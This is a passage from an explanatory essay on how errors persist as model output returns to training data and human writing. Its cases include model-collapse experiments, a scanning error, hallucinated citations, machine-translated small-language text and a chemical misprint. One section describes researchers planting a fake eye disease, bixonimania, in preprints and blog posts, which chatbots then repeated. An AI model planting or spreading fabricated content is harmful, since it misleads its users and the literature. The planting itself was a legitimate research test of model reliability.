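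Programmers may also be working as hard as before but discussing their problems in private. Kallel and El Louadi call this relocation, as opposed to erosion, and point out that figures from a single site aren't enough to distinguish the two. If a programmer solves a new problem in conversation with a chatbot, the chatbot's developer may be able to train on the solution, but other programmers and developers can't read it. Relocation would therefore still supply the human–model loop with new data, but fewer models would be trained on it.

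There is little evidence about effort itself. In a small experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, most people who had written an essay with a language model could not quote from it afterwards. Workplace studies find that people finish tasks faster with AI, and those people may use the saved time to solve harder problems and publish the solutions. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing public contributions from teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times. They acknowledge that this would measure how contributions respond to AI, but not the elasticity in the economic model unless researchers could also separate public from private effort.

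### Several models instead of one

If people contribute less, the variety of language models may matter more. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of AI aggregation, replacing specialised systems with a single global one worsens learning about at least one question. Hodel and West (2025) tested a related idea in an experiment without people, reported in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*.

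Hodel and West randomly divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, either OPT-125m or GPT-2. Each copy trained on its own share and then generated continuations of passages from that share. They pooled and shuffled the continuations and divided them among the copies for the next round. They ran ten rounds and measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text they had set aside.

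To measure diversity they borrowed a formula from ecology, the Hill–Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ w ln w)

Here *w* is each model's share of the group. Four equally common models give a diversity of 4. If one model made up 90% of the group and the other three split the rest equally, the diversity would be about 1.5. In the experiment all shares were equal, so *D* was the number of models.

A single model did best at first because it trained on all the text. Its perplexity then rose quickly, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, a group of four did best. With OPT-350m, a model almost three times as large, a group of 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original Wikipedia text in each round helped the single model most, but using several models was still better.

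Hodel and West's explanation is that a model learns little from text like its own and more from the text of a model that has seen different data. But dividing the text also gives each model less to train on, which helps once the text is bad enough to do harm. They consider this part of the explanation, but their follow-up tests suggest that it can't fully explain the result.

The diversity measure doesn't account for how different the models are, so four identical copies would score 4. The models in the main experiment began as copies and differed only in which random part of the same collection they were trained on. Competing commercial models may differ more in design but share much more of their training data, so counting them would not show how much protection they offer.

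Perplexity can also improve while rare facts disappear. In the first round, the lock-keeper's page would go to only one of the 16 models, so a reader who asked a randomly chosen model about the footbridge would usually get an answer from one that had never seen her page.

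## Where are errors most likely to become fixed?

A wrong date from a plaque and a bug in a program can both end up in a model's training text, but the bug is less likely to stay there. The results on priors, sampling, fresh evidence and double counting suggest five questions that help explain why.

1. Does the error fit what learners already expect? Each learner in a chain applies the prior again, so an expected error tends to come back even after someone corrects it.
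2. Is the correct version rare? A fact that appears on only a page or two can drop out of the next sample by chance, which leaves later learners nothing to recover it from.
3. Is there a cheap outside check? Fresh evidence corrects a belief only if somebody collects it, and fewer people will do so if it takes an afternoon in an archive.
4. Do apparently separate sources share one origin? Anyone who counts copies as independent witnesses becomes more certain with every copy.
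5. Does the error get cited back? A claim that returns with a new source attached looks better supported, although nobody has looked at the world again.

All five factors make the footbridge error likely to become fixed. A model trained on dozens of pages that give 1821 tends to give that date too. Only one page has the right date, and checking it means finding the builder's bill. Those dozens of pages all trace back to one plaque, and the walking guide has added another copy of the error. Documented cases are less clear-cut and show only parts of the human–model loop.

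### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, but by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers that used it. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two unrelated mistakes. First, when two papers from the 1950s were scanned, "vegetative" in one column of text ran into "electron" in another. Then, in 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts instead of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard laboratory technique. This apparently happened because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

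Snoswell and colleagues gave several language models snippets of the original papers to complete. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3, from 2020, consistently did. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, from 2024. The most likely source is Common Crawl, the public web archive.

A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in November 2022 and flagged it on PubPeer, a forum for comments on published research. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found more examples, most of them in articles with authors from Iran. Magazinov suspected that a model had picked up the phrase from a bad scan and that a network of fraudulent authors had reused the model's text.

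That would be most of one cycle of the loop, but the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. GPT-3 clearly learned the phrase from its training text. It plausibly influenced later papers, since the phrase became more common in the 2020s, but the Farsi mistake would explain papers by Iranian authors even if no model was involved. Papers by authors who don't work in Farsi would be stronger evidence of a model's influence. GPT-4o may have learned the phrase from the same old pages as GPT-3, so we can't tell whether the newer papers contributed. A test that starts from the original papers also doesn't measure how often a model would use the phrase in ordinary writing.

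Publishers took some time to remove the phrase. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024, and MDPI changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in another. Elsevier at first defended a third paper, whose editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. An automatic screening tool now checks 130 million articles a week for the phrase.

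Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the nonsense phrase may be permanently embedded in AI systems, but a test of models from 2024 and earlier can't establish that. The correct term, "scanning electron microscopy", is very common, and later models can learn from web articles that now explain the mistake. Snoswell and colleagues point out that filtering out every page containing the nonsense phrase would also remove those explanations.

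### An eye disease invented for a test

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team planted an error by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) about it. At least one preprint stated that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. That April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

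In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested more familiar causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

A peer-reviewed journal article later cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström says this made the models treat it as more real, but she gives no measurements. We also don't know whether the researchers who cited the work first heard of the condition from a chatbot. So the case shows that planted text can reach a model's users and that an imaginary disease can enter the medical literature, but not that one led to the other.

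The chatbots began mentioning the disease within months, which suggests that some of them found the pages by searching the web instead of learning about it in training. The preprint server has taken both papers down, so chatbots can no longer find them there, but this doesn't remove the error from a model that learned it in training.

Something that doesn't exist also does badly on the second question. Nobody publishes a page explaining that a disease is imaginary until it has misled someone, so at first the correct version isn't written down anywhere. Bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page because the experiment became famous.

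### References to papers nobody wrote

The same silence helps citations of nonexistent papers persist. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes handling a manuscript in December 2025 as the editor of an education journal. The manuscript cited "Education governance and datafication", a 2021 paper attributed to Williamson, who had never written it. By March 2026, Williamson had come across multiple citations of it, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026).

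Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of this hallucinated reference. The study, which drew on 137 papers, found that such citations are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. It found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases.

If the combination is predictable, two authors who have never seen each other's work can get the same imaginary paper from a model. Their references then look like independent evidence that the paper exists, although both come from the same tendency in the model. Authors can also copy a reference from one another. Copying usually preserves the year and the journal, while repeated invention should produce variations. Rolling Stone reports that the academic Andrew Heiss, trying to track down bogus references, found dozens of published articles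 that relied on slight variations of the same made-up studies, which looks more like repeated invention. Exact duplicates are harder to interpret, because a model can also produce the same fake reference twice.

Invented references are still fairly uncommon but spreading. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked all the papers from three major language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers. A larger number of suspicious references turned out to be ordinary mistakes. At the worst-affected conference, 2.3% of the papers had an invented reference.

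Invented references can persist even though anyone can look them up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that once a paper containing invented references is published, they spread into the search engines and citation databases that people use to check references. A careful author may then find the imaginary paper in a database and conclude that it exists. The study also found that the real references in these papers favour more productive and influential authors than the references in matched papers do. Models may therefore be steering authors towards well-known work, although authors who leave their references to a model may also differ from others in other ways.

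There is evidence that invented references spread from models into papers and from papers into databases. It is still a conjecture that later models pick them up from those papers and databases. *GhostCite* (2026) says only that future models trained on these papers may reproduce the references. Web search helps newer models avoid inventing references, according to Digital Humanities Now, but it could also lead them to an imaginary paper that a database already lists.

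### Languages with few writers

In a language with few writers, a small amount of machine-made text can exceed what people have written. Suppose someone adds 100 machine-translated articles to an encyclopedia. They would make up 1% of the articles if people had already written 10,000, but 91% if people had written ten.

Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them contributed to the Greenlandic Wikipedia over two decades, so few people could correct its errors. In September 2025 a committee of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, agreed to close the site. In its decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee blamed experimental translation programs and later AI tools such as Google Translate for frequently producing nonsense that could misrepresent the language. A single active administrator had been deleting this nonsense. Larger communities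 can guard against such errors better. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report that Wikipedia editors restricted several paid translators after finding that their AI translations had added errors.

Other small editions also depend heavily on machines. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) audited 889 Wikipedia articles for signs that a bot or a translation tool had produced them. It flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 13.3% of all the articles and 7% or less in most European languages. A flag doesn't mean an article is wrong, since a person may have corrected the translation. But translation makes one source look like several. If the English article gives the wrong date for a bridge, its Swahili and Hindi translations will seem to confirm it.

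There is direct evidence that machine translations reach Yiddish training data. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a collection of web text in 101 languages that developers used to train the model mT5.

| What the pages labelled as Yiddish contained | Share of about 144,000 pages |
|---|---|
| Text from known Yiddish sources | 42.2% |
| Machine-translated text | 29.8% |
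| Hebrew mistaken for Yiddish | 21.9% |
| Fragments, multilingual pages and small uncatalogued sources | 6.2% |

This establishes the link that is missing for the invented references, because a later model's training text included the output of translation programs. But nobody has shown that Yiddish speakers changed how they write after reading such pages, so the Yiddish case also shows only part of a turn of the loop between people and models.

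As a remedy, Katz and colleagues assembled a new collection of 915 million words, almost four fifths of it from scanned books, and trained the open model Llama 3.1 8B further on it. The resulting model did better than other open models of similar size on the team's Yiddish tests and wrote more natural Yiddish, with fewer German-sounding forms. The comparison models were general-purpose, so some of the gain may come from the amount of Yiddish in the new collection rather than its quality.

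Unlike many languages, Yiddish has a far richer literature in print than online. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* estimates that mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and applications don't support over 6,000 of the world's more than 7,000 living languages. People who can't easily type their language online supply little new text that could correct a model. Groups who speak a large language but share their knowledge mostly by speech, such as canal workers, also supply little.

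Rare forms can disappear from large languages too. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes experiments in which translation programs favoured the French masculine *président* over the feminine *présidente*, and the feminine plural *présidentes* vanished altogether. Vanmassenhove expects minority languages and those with many word forms to suffer most as model output returns to training data. This prediction fits the arithmetic of small collections, but it rests on earlier studies, including Vanmassenhove's own translation experiments, not on measurements of a full loop.

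### Checks that people use

An easy check doesn't prevent errors if nobody does it. Shirriff (2025), in *Why do people keep writing about the imaginary compound Cr2Gr2Te6?*, came across that formula in the journal *Science*. There is no element Gr. The correct formula is Cr2Ge2Te6, where Ge is germanium, and the 2017 paper that *Science* cited has it right. Shirriff found the same misprint in publications from 2019, 2021 and 2023. Some authors may have copied it from others, but Shirriff allows that they could all have made the same typing mistake, since E and R are next to each other on the keyboard. Either way, authors, reviewers and editors missed an error they could have caught by looking at the periodic table, and this could have happened without a language model.

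An error is much more likely to survive repeated copying when few people check claims before copying them. Suppose a check always detects an error and stops it from spreading. If half of the people who copy a claim check it first, the error has a 0.1% chance of surviving ten copies. If one in a hundred checks, the chance is 90%.

Software comes closest to checking everything, because programmers can automatically rerun the same tests after every change. Model developers can also use those tests to filter model-written code before training on it. Proof checkers do this for mathematics, accepting a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions, regardless of who wrote it or how plausible it seems.

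These checks have another advantage over a citation database. A proof checker applies the same rules after someone submits a bad proof, while a database takes in the very papers that people use it to check. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and a proof checker can't tell whether a formal definition captures what mathematicians meant by it. Neither checks the explanations that people write around code and proofs, so an incorrect comment about why a program works can circulate as easily as a wrong date.

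Publishing a correction can also help. One reader of Shirriff's post reported that ChatGPT recognised the misprint, and another replied that it did so only because it found Shirriff's post. Blog comments are weak evidence, but if the second reader was right, a single correction was enough for a chatbot that searches the web to recognise the error.

### How the cases compare

The scores in the table below are inferred from the theory, and nobody has tested whether they predict how long an error lasts. A "yes" in any column means the error should be harder to remove. The columns don't deserve equal weight, because a check that people use regularly can stop an error that has a "yes" in every other column.

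The documented cases are also a biased sample. People noticed most of these errors because they looked absurd to someone who knew the subject, or because the person who could refute them happened to see them. A plausible wrong date doesn't attract that attention, so the errors most likely to become fixed are probably missing from the record. The table includes the footbridge to represent them.

| Error | Learners expect it | Correct version is rare | No outside check in regular use | Sources share an origin | Cited back |
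|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1821 for the footbridge (invented example) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine-made text in small languages | Yes, if it follows the patterns of larger ones | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes, in Yiddish training text |
| Williamson's imaginary paper | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably | Yes, in other papers |
| Bixonimania | Partly | At first | Partly | Yes | Yes, in a journal article |
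| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Partly | No | No longer | Probably | Unclear |
| Cr2Gr2Te6 | No | No | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| A bug that an automatic test covers | Possibly | Possibly | No | Possibly | Rarely |
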